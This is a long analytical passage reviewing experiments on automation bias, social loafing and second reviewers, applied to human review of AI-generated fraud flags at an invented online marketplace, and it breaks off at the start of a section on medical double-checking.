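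Labels attributed to a human shifted the answers as much as labels attributed to a computer, even though 18% of the volunteers said they did not trust a human to identify a person, compared with 8% for a computer. This suggests that a second reviewer who can see a colleague's "confirmed" may be swayed by both that decision and the AI's flag. Howard and colleagues also point out that people and software may confuse the same faces. If so, the incorrect flags that reach reviewers will tend to be ones that people also find hard to judge.

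Telling people to disregard the verdict doesn't remove its influence. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants followed on-screen labels despite being told to ignore them. The influence also grows when the evidence is poor. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) reports that an algorithm's verdict swayed people more when the faces were masked.

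### Overruling the machine, rightly and wrongly

Ideally, a reviewer and the software would correct each other's errors and do better together than either alone. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, such teams have fallen far short of this in the few face-matching experiments that have tested them.

Hua and colleagues measured how people fall short in both directions. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Each person gave an answer, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the experimenters had told everyone so. Seeing its verdicts raised people's accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but agreeing with it every time would have raised their accuracy to 92.3%.

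On the six pairs that the system got wrong, people did worse after seeing its verdict than before. They gave up 31% of their correct answers when they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and about 45% when they had seen them for two or five. The difference was not statistically significant, with only two such pairs at each viewing time. The published counts imply that people who disagreed with the system gave way only somewhat less often when it was wrong (40% of the time) than when it was right (roughly half). Their own confidence made more difference. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer on 33% of the pairs where their first answer was a guess, and on 7% of those where they had felt definite.

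The photographs disappeared before the system's verdict came up, so nobody could look again. The system's errors were also on pairs that were relatively hard for the real software behind the simulation. A reviewer who still has the records open should be able to do better, if she rechecks them when her judgment differs from the software's.

Simple deference does not describe these results well, because participants kept many of their wrong answers even when they saw correct verdicts. Hua and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which participants fell short of full accuracy even though every verdict they saw was correct. At the marketplace, reviewers who rejected correct flags in this way would release thieves.

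Many people also rejected wrong outputs. In the experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 24 of 42 students did so in the first experiment and 77 of 88 in the second. The second result was better partly because half of the 88 had seen the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. Two of those 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in a row just before the error made no significant difference. Students who had seen an early failure also checked more thoroughly when the aid was right, opening 97% of the necessary readings instead of 92%, and they kept this up as their trust in the aid recovered.

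Professional experience may offer only limited protection. Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student or a volunteer, but Manzey and colleagues also describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with simulated icing on the wings or tail. An aid helped the pilots when it identified the icing correctly, but when it was wrong, they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the aid. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

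Experiencing the aid's mistakes helped the students most, and they learned of the first one within minutes. A reviewer at the marketplace gets less of this experience, because she learns that she closed an honest seller's account only if he appeals and someone tells her the result. She could confirm false flags for months and still believe that the software had never misled her.

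## Two people checking the same automation: laboratory experiments

Only a few experimenters have compared how much two people catch when checking the same automation with how much one person catches. Skitka used a flight simulator. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin used a simulated chemical plant, and later images that resemble breast scans. The results range from no benefit to nearly twice as many targets found. Much of this variation seems to come from how much one person missed and what the second person could do about it.

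### A pilot and a co-pilot

Skitka had reasons to expect either result. People often do well-practised tasks better when others are present, which psychologists call social facilitation. But they may also put in less effort. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that she cites, people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes.

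She recruited 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. Each crew flew four simulated flights with the joystick, gauges, map and automated aid of her earlier study. As before, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, and the students knew that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, she randomly assigned one student to be the pilot, who held the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the displays but also had 75 two-digit multiplication problems to work through, which stood in for navigation and radio duties.

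Skitka also varied the training. She told one group of crews that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that they had to. A third group also had to check every directive, and she explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids and how this leads to omission and commission errors. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" with each directive.

On average, crews followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives and missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events. Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt significantly changed either number. Crews that had heard about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for crews that were only told to verify and 3.84 for crews that only knew they could verify. Hearing about the errors didn't reduce the number of events crews missed. Skitka later published the experiment with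 Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt as *Automation bias and errors* (2000), which also concluded that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make both kinds of error.

The experiment was big enough to detect a large benefit. If a lone student follows half of the six wrong directives, and each member of a pair can independently stop an error, pairs would follow a quarter of them, or 1.5 instead of 3. With 48 crews of each kind and a standard deviation of 1.88, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.4. The experiment would therefore very likely have detected a gap of 1.5 errors, but it could easily have missed a gap of half an error.

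However, the co-pilot could not block the pilot's action. If she noticed that a gauge was normal, she had to tell him before he pressed the button, and he could still press it. Under a two-reviewer rule, nothing happens to the account until the second reviewer also approves. Skitka's result is therefore stronger evidence about adding a helper who has other work to do than about adding someone whose consent is required. The result also doesn't show why the co-pilots helped so little. Nobody recorded where they looked, so they may have left the monitoring to the pilot or been busy with their multiplication task.

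Pairs of professional pilots also made these errors in a parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center. That study had no one-person crews, so it couldn't show whether pairs made fewer errors than a pilot flying alone.

The training result suggests that ordering reviewers to verify every flag is not enough. Skitka's students were told to verify every directive, but this made no significant difference until she also explained what goes wrong and why. Even then, they followed 43% of the wrong directives. The comparison also covers only wrong directives, so general suspicion of the aid could also have improved the students' scores, though it might have led them to ignore more of the correct directives.

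### Fewer checks with a partner at the next desk

The Berlin researchers recorded what each person checked. In 2016, Cymek and colleagues had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated control room with three tasks at once. Participants ordered chemicals by doing sums within ten seconds, exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed sequence, and supervised an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis such as "temperature high" and the action it was about to take. To check this, a participant had to click on two readings. If the participant did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and another one followed. The session lasted about 48 minutes and included 144 of these decisions.

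Some participants did everything alone. Others shared the supervision with a partner they had met at the start, who sat at the next desk behind a partition. Partners couldn't talk or see each other's screens. They knew that only their joint performance would count, and that both would get credit if either caught an error.

People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions on average. People with a partner each checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Between them, the two partners checked 125 different decisions, which was not significantly more than the 112 checked by one person alone (p = 0.18). Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel out the whole gain in reliability from adding a second person.

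The same figures are also consistent with a benefit from pairing. A person working alone left 32 decisions unchecked and a pair left 19, which is 40% fewer. The experiment was too small to distinguish a reduction of that size from chance, so it doesn't rule one out. The published test may also overstate how much data there was, because its degrees of freedom imply one score per team member, as if each pair had been counted twice. Pairs still lost much of the possible benefit to loafing. Two partners who each checked as much as a lone person, independently of each other, would have left only about seven decisions unchecked.

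The pairs' advantage also shrank. They were clearly ahead for the first eight minutes, but then people working alone began to check more and people with partners slightly less, and the two were almost level for most of the remaining session. Reviewers of flags may share a queue with the same colleague for years, and nobody knows whether the decline would continue. They might not notice it themselves. The participants with partners agreed that they weren't solely responsible for the supervision, but they rated their motivation no lower than the others did.

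In two earlier experiments from the same laboratory, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013) told some participants that a crewmate was also supervising the automation. Here too, these participants checked less than those working alone and had a higher risk of omission errors. Neither team compared a pair's combined performance with one person's, and people working alone did so well that there was little left to improve.

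In the 2016 experiment the automation never made a mistake, because Cymek and colleagues wanted people to come to trust it as they would trust most real systems. The counts therefore measure checking, not errors caught. The two can differ, as when students in the space-capsule experiment opened contradictory readings without taking them in.

### When each partner expects feedback

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek reported two experiments in which the automation did fail. Again, some people supervised it alone and others with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only the team's performance to count, while others expected feedback on their own performance after the session.

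People who expected feedback only on their team's result checked less and each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and their pairs did better than one person.

A 25% loss isn't enough by itself to explain why the other pairs gained nothing. Let d be the share of failures that a person finds when working alone, so that each loafing partner finds 0.75d. If the partners' misses are independent, the pair finds

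1 − (1 − 0.75d)²

By this calculation, two loafing partners find more failures than one person working alone whenever the lone person finds fewer than about 89% of them. If the lone person finds 50%, the pair finds 61%. If the lone person finds 80%, the pair finds 84%, but if the lone person finds 95%, the pair finds only 92%. So either the people working alone found nearly everything, or partners tended to overlook the same failures, or the pairs had a modest advantage that the experiments were too small to detect.

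This much loafing would raise each reviewer's chance of confirming a false flag in the invented marketplace from 0.5 to 0.625. The pair would then escalate 78 of the 200 false flags if their verdicts were independent, and about 106 if the correlation were 0.6, compared with the 100 that a lone reviewer confirms. Loafing as large as that found in Berlin would therefore erase the benefit of a second reviewer if both tend to believe the same misleading flags, but not if they make their mistakes independently.

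Individual feedback is an attractive remedy because just expecting it was enough. But Cymek could promise it truthfully because she knew when the automation had failed. The marketplace could score reviewers only on cases with known answers, and the choice of cases would matter. Reviewers who get feedback only about thieves they released will expect blame for releasing people, but not for confirming false flags.

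Feedback only brought partners back to the level of a person working alone, and a person working alone with an automated aid still follows some of its errors.

### The second person in line

Partners in the chemical plant worked in parallel, but the marketplace uses sequential review. Cymek and Manzey tested sequential checks in 2022, once with the first result hidden and once with it shown. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes those experiments and then reports two new ones.

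Participants in the 2022 study did three tasks at once, including checking the quality of chemicals. When the second checker couldn't see the first checker's ratings, neither partner checked less than someone working alone. Second checkers who could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less and found fewer defects, and they didn't put the effort they saved into their other tasks. First checkers, who knew that a colleague would see their ratings, kept up their effort. In both versions, pairs checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

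Cymek then tested whether this would also happen to people who had only one task. Her participants searched 320 images of grey noise, four at a time, for the letter E and had to ignore the letter F. As in the circuit-board experiment, they had to move the mouse to see each part of a blurred image clearly. There were 36 Es, and 90% of the images contained none. A frame around the images changed colour after 24 seconds and again after 36 to hurry participants.

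Some participants worked alone. The others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team and that only the team's result would count. Their computers weren't connected, and Cymek combined the results of two people afterwards. In one experiment, with 60 participants in the analysis, inspectors knew that neither would see the other's marks. In the other, with 57, the second inspector saw red squares that seemed to come from a partner. The squares actually came from a script that marked every target in the first 240 images and none of the nine targets in the last 80.

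The combined results were very similar:

| Average result | One person | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden: targets found, out of 9 per block of 80 images | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks shown: targets found, out of the 9 in the last 80 images | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Marks shown: false marks in all 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

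When the marks were hidden, first and second inspectors searched for about as long as people working alone and covered about as much of each image. Pairs found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person, but they also made more false marks, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6.

These pairs missed targets almost independently, which the arithmetic of paired review treats as the good case. First inspectors missed 50% of the targets and second inspectors missed 54%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 27% of the targets, and the actual figure was 29%. The formula for two reviewers gives a correlation of about 0.07. The letters were hard to see, but nothing in the images led two people towards the same wrong answer. Inspectors probably missed letters because they moved the mouse too quickly over different places. A misleading case summary would be more likely to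 lead both reviewers to the same error.

With the marks shown, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6, which did not differ significantly from either. The second inspectors were therefore less thorough than their partners, but not clearly loafing. Part of the gap may have arisen because first inspectors took extra care, knowing that somebody would see their marks. The second inspectors seem to have been partly aware of easing off. They agreed somewhat less strongly than first inspectors that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, though the difference just missed statistical significance.

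Cymek found no clear advantage to either hiding the marks or showing them. The comparison leaves out the case that matters most to someone reviewing flags, a false mark by the first inspector, because the script marked only targets. Second inspectors could remove a partner's mark but never saw a false one. To calculate the pair's false marks, Cymek combined the second inspector's marks with those of a real first inspector whose work the second had never seen. The pair's count therefore includes all of the first inspector's 3.84 false marks. A second inspector who had seen them might have removed some or left them all in place.

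### How good the first person seems to be

The script found every target for three-quarters of the session, while real people in the first position found about 45%. Cymek deliberately made the script reliable, because people are more likely to loaf when they think a colleague has the work under control.

A 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, summarised by Cymek, supports this. People checking a document that somebody else had already reviewed spent less time on it and missed more errors when the first reviewer had been highly reliable. Neither effect appeared when the first reviewer had been less reliable.

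People checking a colleague's work seem to be influenced less by the colleague's reputation than by the mistakes they see. Bertović had people search ultrasound images of a copper component for flaws after a supposed first inspection, which had found only 66% of them, and told some participants that the first inspector was highly experienced. Those participants found as many flaws as the others, presumably because both groups soon saw how much the first inspector had missed. Similarly, the students in the space-capsule experiment checked an automated aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail.

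This is discouraging for the second reviewer at the marketplace. In the worked example, her colleague is right about 88% of the cases that reach her, and will seem even more reliable because the mistakes are seldom discovered.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in so many ways that no single cause stands out:

| Experiment | One person | Pair | Could each see the other's result? | Other tasks at the same time |
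|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka: simulated flights | Resisted about 46% of wrong directives (average of all crews) | No significant difference | Yes, same controls and displays | Yes |
| Cymek and colleagues: chemical plant | Checked 78% of decisions | Checked 87% | No | Yes |
| Cymek: marks hidden | Found 40% of targets | Found 71% | No | No |
| Cymek: marks shown | Found 36% of targets | Found 67% | Second inspector saw scripted marks | No |

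Pairs gained more in the image search partly because they had more room to improve. A person working alone missed 60% of the targets there, but left only 22% of decisions unchecked in the other experiment. Pairs would therefore have gained more in the image search even if people had loafed equally in both experiments. This favours a second reviewer where false flags often get past the first one, provided that the two don't make the same mistakes. Skitka's crews also had plenty of room to improve but didn't, so the co-pilot's lack of a veto and her multiplication problems look more important.

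It is harder to explain why people loafed in the chemical plant experiment but not in the image search with hidden marks. Participants in both experiments expected to be scored only as a team, so that can't be the whole reason. Nor can having several tasks at once, because the checkers in the 2022 study also had three tasks and did not loaf when the first result was hidden. Cymek still suspects that a heavy workload makes loafing worse once the second person can see the first result. She proposes running the same task with and without other work to test this.

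The difficulty of the task may account for some of the difference. Karau and Williams theorize that people work hard in a group only to the extent that they expect their own effort to affect a result they care about. Clicking on two readings is easy, and one diligent person can do it for every decision, so a partner's clicks may seem unnecessary. A second search is more obviously useful when the task is to find a faint letter in noise, which is hard. This explanation assumes that the image searchers could sense how badly they were doing, even though they got no feedback on how many letters they had missed.

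Flag review involves both easy and difficult steps. One person could easily open the courier receipts in every case, and a reviewer may well assume that her colleague has done it. Deciding whether eleven parcels and a new bank account amount to theft is difficult, so a second opinion is less likely to feel redundant. If this account is right, reviewers will neglect the receipts, which would have saved the seller.

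Time on task can't show whether someone is loafing. In *Lean back or lean in?*, inspectors who worked after a robot spent as long searching as people who worked alone, but still appeared to find fewer of the defects the robot had missed. Cymek's second inspectors might have been less attentive in the same way, but they found slightly more targets than people working alone when the marks were hidden, and only slightly fewer when the marks were shown.

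### From overlooked defects to false flags

Under a two-reviewer rule, finding the reason a flag is false corresponds to finding the target in these experiments. The Berlin researchers credited a pair with finding the target if either member found it. This matches a rule that lets either reviewer release the case, but not one that sends disagreements to a third reviewer.

In this comparison, a false mark corresponds to releasing a real thief. Pairs made about twice as many false marks as one person, but the numbers were tiny, three in 320 images. Once somebody has sharpened a letter, it is clear whether it is an E, whereas a reviewer can study every record of a stolen account and still believe that the owner is honest. Adding a second reviewer is therefore likely to cause more of these errors with flags than it did in the image search.

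The second person also sees a different set of cases. Cymek's second inspectors saw all the images, including those in which the first inspector had found nothing, whereas the marketplace's second reviewer sees only the cases that the first one confirmed. In the worked example, this lowers the share of false flags from 20% in the original queue to about 12% in the second reviewer's queue. People tend to miss what they rarely encounter, which visual search researchers call the low-prevalence effect. A competent first reviewer could therefore make the second one's task harder by removing the false flags that would have kept her alert. Where most flags are false to begin with, real violations would be the rare cases, and reviewers would tend to miss those instead.

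The experiments also differ in the kind of error people had to catch. Skitka's aid is the closest match to a false flag because it called for action that the evidence did not support, but her co-pilots had no veto. In the Berlin plant, each partner could intervene against a wrong diagnosis, but the published comparison counts the automation failures found without separating false alarms from missed problems. The image search used no automation, and the second inspector's risk was overlooking what her partner had failed to mark. An experiment could fill the gap by showing two people the same false flag, giving each the power to release the case, and comparing them with one person.

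Ideally, such an experiment would use people who already know each other. Cymek's participants were equally inexperienced and hadn't met before the session, so none of them had to contradict a supervisor or a friend. She also suspects that people feel more closely observed in a laboratory than at work, and that they might loaf more in real workplaces.

McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route in a simulation (*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*). Pairs who checked independently identified these trains more accurately than pairs who checked together. Interruptions made no measurable difference. Since everyone worked in pairs, the experiment doesn't show whether either arrangement was better than one person checking alone.

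McMullan and colleagues also found that people were more accurate when they only had to match items than when they had to analyse and combine information. A marketplace reviewer does some matching, such as comparing a parcel number with a courier receipt. She has to analyse and combine information when all the records are genuine and she must judge whether an honest seller would have produced them.

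## Reviewers who confer or see another opinion: experiments with AI advice

Unlike Cymek's inspectors, who never spoke to each other, reviewers in the same office can talk. They can share what each has found, but if both are unsure, the AI's flag may be the easiest answer to agree on.

### Groups that had to agree

*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three, all paid online workers. They read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. Each profile came with a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that many US states have used.

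Everyone first practised on eight defendants and learned the true outcomes, so they could see that COMPAS got only five right. They then judged six more without feedback. Group members discussed each case in a chat window and couldn't move on until they had all chosen the same answer.

| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected COMPAS when it was right | 37% | 24% |
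| Correct answers overall | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first two differences were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not (p = 0.45). People working alone followed right predictions 10 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and groups 8 points more often. Groups were therefore no better at telling a good prediction from a bad one, although they agreed with COMPAS more often.

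Discussion did have one benefit, a smaller racial gap in accuracy. People working alone were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about White ones, while groups were only about 2 points less accurate. Groups and individuals did not differ significantly on two other main measures of fairness.

The comparison is not perfectly random. Of the 93 people working alone, 22 had waited for a group that never formed, and 43 groups had lost a member who dropped out or stopped taking part. The 68% also combines false flags with missed reoffenders, so the rate for false flags alone could be higher or lower. The published error rates imply that COMPAS was wrong about 13 of the 30 defendants in the pool. It predicted a new crime for five who committed none, and no crime for eight who reoffended.

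### The prediction as a tiebreaker

In the chat logs, many discussions started from the COMPAS prediction, which may help explain why groups followed it so often. In one, the first message was "I agree with the machine prediction." Some members cited the prediction to support a view they already held, others argued about whether it made sense, and some groups never mentioned it.

When members couldn't agree, they sometimes followed the prediction. In one group discussing a man charged with stealing a car, one member thought he might reoffend and another thought he would not. A third wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine," and the first gave way.

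A firm objection could also turn a group against the prediction. In another chat, one member began by saying that the case could go either way and that the machine predicted a new crime. A second member disagreed, because this was only the defendant's second offence and the first was a juvenile one. The other two accepted this at once. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow the machine when everyone's opinion is weak, and reject it when someone strongly disagrees. Group members were also more confident than people who worked alone when they rejected a wrong prediction.

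Tiebreaking in the machine's favour could explain most of the difference between groups and people working alone. Suppose that group members form their opinions independently and, like people alone, each have a 53% chance of siding with a wrong prediction. In a group of three, the majority then sides with it about 54% of the time. In a pair, both members side with it 28% of the time and they disagree 50% of the time. If pairs settle every disagreement in the machine's favour, they follow 78% of wrong predictions. The average across the 49 groups of three and the 43 pairs is then 65%, close to the 68% observed. For right predictions, the same calculation gives 77%, and the observed figure was 76%.

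The match could be a coincidence, since the published results don't separate pairs from groups of three and other habits could produce the same totals. But the calculation shows that a group can follow a machine more often than individuals do, even if no member trusts the machine more than they would alone.

These groups had no rule for handling disagreement. Under a two-reviewer rule that releases the case if either person rejects the flag, the AI's prediction can't settle a disagreement. Two people with the same independent opinions, voting separately under that rule, would have followed 28% of the wrong predictions. They would also have followed only 40% of the right ones, while the groups followed 76%.

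### Puzzles with an answer that people can prove

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, found that groups relied on the machine's advice less than individuals did. The participants were master's students, who had three minutes for each of 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles. The advice seemed to come from a chatbot, but the researchers had prepared it. Thirteen answers were right and six were wrong, and the researchers put nine right answers first to build trust.

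Every student first answered alone. Then 22 of them saw the advice and gave a final answer by themselves, while the rest worked in groups of four. Some groups discussed the puzzle for a minute, agreed on an answer, and then had a minute with the advice. Other groups saw the advice first and then had two minutes to discuss it.

Groups were less likely than individuals to switch from a correct answer to the machine's wrong one. Groups that saw the advice first ended with 79% of the puzzles right, and groups that talked first ended with 75%. Individuals got 69% right, and the machine got 68%.

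These figures come from very few groups. The text gives the number as six, but the statistics fit seven, of which three saw the advice first and four talked first. One puzzle changes a group's score by about 5 points, so a 4-point gap between the two kinds of group is not evidence that either order is better. The groups that talked first were misled by wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often. They had only half as long with the advice, so the two kinds of group differed in more than the order.

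Natali and colleagues' own counts cast doubt on their conclusion that talking to peers improves performance more than AI does. The two effects can be separated only in the groups that talked before seeing the AI's advice. Combining these students' first answers, weighted by confidence, gave 38 errors. The groups made 32 errors after discussion and 19 after seeing the advice. Most of the improvement came after the advice, although the groups could also keep talking during that one-minute stage.

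The type of task may explain why these groups resisted wrong advice and the COMPAS groups did not. A student who has solved a logic puzzle can prove the answer to the others, but people discussing a defendant by chat cannot prove that he will not reoffend. Unlike the COMPAS groups, the students had also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's.

Flag review includes questions that evidence can settle and questions that require judgment. A courier receipt can prove that the seller posted a parcel. But if both reviewers have read everything and still disagree about whether the sales look like theft, they are in much the same position as the COMPAS groups, and they can use the score of 93 to break the tie.

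### Another opinion on the screen

Reviewers can also influence each other without talking, when one sees the other's verdict. Lu, Wang and Yin tested this in three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024). Online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, and could always see an AI model's verdict. The model was right about 15 of them.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the opinion of another worker, who had judged the same reviews without the AI. Lu and colleagues chose three sets of these workers, who agreed with the AI on 77%, 50% and 30% of the reviews, respectively.

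All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. With the opinions that agreed most often, participants followed the AI's wrong verdicts about 12 percentage points less often and rejected its correct ones about 6 points more often. Accuracy did not change significantly, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. At the invented marketplace, where 800 of 1,000 flags are true, changes of this size would spare 24 more honest sellers but clear 49 more thieves.

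Many of the second opinions were wrong. Judging by the published agreement rates, workers in the middle set were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and workers in the lowest set about 42% of the time. Yet over-reliance fell most among participants who saw the lowest set, because those opinions contradicted the AI most often. A fall in over-reliance is therefore weak evidence that people examined a case more carefully.

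The median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, although the 20 film reviews contained 280 to 300 words each. Few people can read at least 5,600 words in three minutes, so most participants probably skimmed the text and relied on the verdicts. The experiment is therefore a poor model of conscientious review, though it may fairly represent a reviewer who confirms a flag after forty seconds.

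A second opinion that contradicted the AI made participants less likely to follow it, whether the AI was right or wrong. Lu and colleagues think participants may have used disagreement as a rough sign that the AI was unreliable, without working out who was right. An agreeing opinion did not make them more likely to follow the AI than if they had seen no second opinion. Seeing that a colleague has confirmed a flag may therefore not make a second reviewer more likely to follow the AI. But participants saw a mixture of agreement and disagreement, and the disagreements may have made them warier of the AI in general.

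The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. The opinions were all drawn from the same earlier answers, but Lu and colleagues told some participants that they came from another worker and others that they came from a second AI model. How often people followed the first AI depended significantly on how often the opinions contradicted it, but not on their stated source. In two of the four groups that saw second opinions, people were significantly less accurate than those who saw none.

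The stated source probably mattered little because it gave participants no useful information. A "positive" and a "negative" verdict can't both be right, so the disagreement is a reason for doubt whoever gave them. To decide which was wrong, participants would have needed reasons or a record of past accuracy, and they had neither for the second opinion. Howard and colleagues similarly found that labels on faces shifted people's answers equally whether they were attributed to a human or a computer.

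Lu and colleagues did not show that a second AI model could replace a second reviewer, because they kept the opinions the same and changed only the label. A real second model might make many of the same mistakes as the first, especially if both learned from similar data, and would then not contradict the first model in the cases where reviewers most need a contradiction.

### Opinions on request

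A second opinion does the most harm when it contradicts a correct verdict. In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues let some of the 336 participants press a button to see another worker's opinion. The researchers hoped that participants would do this mainly when the AI was wrong.

Fewer than 40% of the people who could request a second opinion ever did. Across everyone who had the option, under-reliance rose and over-reliance did not fall significantly. Results were better in a later analysis of 31 people who had asked at least once for an opinion from the set that usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who had no access to second opinions. Those who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong verdicts, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more of its right ones. Their accuracy was not significantly different,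 at 73% compared with 69%.

When the opinions came from the set that usually contradicted the AI, people who asked for them also followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts but rejected more of its right ones. The favourable result therefore depends on a small subgroup and on fairly good second opinions. People who choose to ask may also differ from others in ways that matching on age, education and similar traits doesn't account for.

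The participants had little sense of when they needed help. Those in the favourable subgroup asked for an opinion on 51% of the reviews that the AI got wrong and on 47% of those it got right. This is a serious weakness for any procedure that lets the first reviewer decide whether to get a second review. The marketplace reviewer who confirmed the camera seller's flag after ninety seconds, for example, had no doubts and would not have asked for one.

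### When all the advice agrees

A single contradiction can strongly affect people who already have the right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had participants each make 50 predictions about people's incomes, reoffending or speed dates. Participants gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI models, and then gave a final answer. Each model was right 70% of the time, and its advice included a short written explanation.

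Three models improved accuracy over one for incomes and dates but not significantly for reoffending, and five brought no further gain. With three models, participants reacted very differently depending on whether all three agreed:

| Task | Kept a right answer when most models were wrong: all three agreed / one dissented | Switched from a wrong answer when most models were right: all three agreed / one dissented |
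|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% / 60% | 90% / 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% / 75% | 54% / 31% |
| Dating | 32% / 65% | 59% / 37% |

When all three models were wrong about an income, participants who had started with the right answer abandoned it about four times in five. When one model agreed with them, they abandoned it only two times in five. One participant wrote that the majority "seemed more correct" when the AI repeatedly presented views different from their own. But a dissenting model also made people more likely to keep wrong answers, much as a contradicting opinion did for film reviews.

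The models disagreed because of natural differences between them, so the cases that split them may have been harder. It is also reasonable to give more weight to three models that agree than to two that a third contradicts. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from this sensible weighting and how much from pressure to conform. Disagreement was also useful only up to a point, since advice from five models that split three to two no longer improved people's accuracy.

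This matters for sequential review because every case that reaches the second reviewer has two verdicts in favour of escalation, one from the software and one from the first reviewer. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict, as in some of Cymek's experiments, doesn't help much if the second reviewer knows that only confirmed cases reach her.

### A machine that argues against the machine

If dissent is useful but rare, an organisation could appoint someone to provide it. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave this job to GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model much weaker than current ones. In their experiment, 120 groups of two or three people predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member made a prediction alone, saw a separate AI program's prediction, and then joined a discussion before the group decided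 by majority.

The language model argued against either the program's prediction or most members' initial opinion. In one version, it posted three short objections and nothing more. In the other, it read the chat and replied when a member's reasoning supported the side it was assigned to oppose.

Only one of the four versions of the devil's advocate, the one that argued against the program's prediction and replied to members, made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a devil's advocate. The improvement was small, at 0.135 on a standardised scale (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269, p = 0.047). With four versions compared, at least one result this strong would occur by chance roughly one time in six. Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on how well groups used the advice.

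Members who worked with the version that made groups most accurate gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. An organisation that judged the tool by a staff survey might therefore drop it.

This kind of devil's advocate would have a harder job in flag review. It would argue for release in every case, including the 80% of marketplace flags that are true, so reviewers could not tell from its objections alone which flags to doubt. It could help by naming a specific record to open, such as the courier receipts. If it only produced plausible excuses for the seller, it might persuade reviewers to release thieves.

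### Separate verdicts or a conversation

In the marketplace example, two independent reviewers who judge the 1,000 flags separately escalate 50 false flags. They disagree about another 100 false flags and about 76 thefts. Discussing the disagreements can't reduce the 50 false escalations, because the rule already releases every disputed case. It can only help catch some of the 76 thefts, at the risk of closing some of the 100 honest accounts.

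Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how the reviewers settle their disagreements. If they look at the records again and follow the better evidence, they may recover many thefts while closing few additional honest accounts. If they defer to the flag, as some of the COMPAS groups did, they escalate every disputed case. The pair then closes 150 honest accounts, compared with 100 for one reviewer working alone, because one reviewer's confirmation is now enough to escalate a case. Radiologists who disagree about a scan often hold a consensus meeting, which carries the same risk if a machine has marked the image.

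Discussion could protect more honest sellers only in the 50 cases that both reviewers would have confirmed separately. It might do so when each reviewer has noticed a different reason for doubt. One may have seen that the parcels were real, and the other may have read the seller's message about his new bank. Either fact alone could fit a careful thief, so both reviewers might confirm the flag when working alone, but the two facts together might persuade them to release the account. The group experiments could not test this, because all members of a group saw the same profile or puzzle.

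## Medical evidence: second readers of scans and double checks of medicines

Hospitals have long asked a second person to check scans and medicines, and they often learn later who was right. A biopsy can show whether a suspected breast cancer is real, and a cancer that radiologists missed may appear before the woman's next appointment. An organisation that closes an account seldom gets either kind of evidence.

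The answers are imperfect, because a missed cancer can take years to appear and screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. But screening records contain tens of thousands of false alarms raised by professionals at work, far more than any laboratory experiment has produced.

### From a scan to a recall

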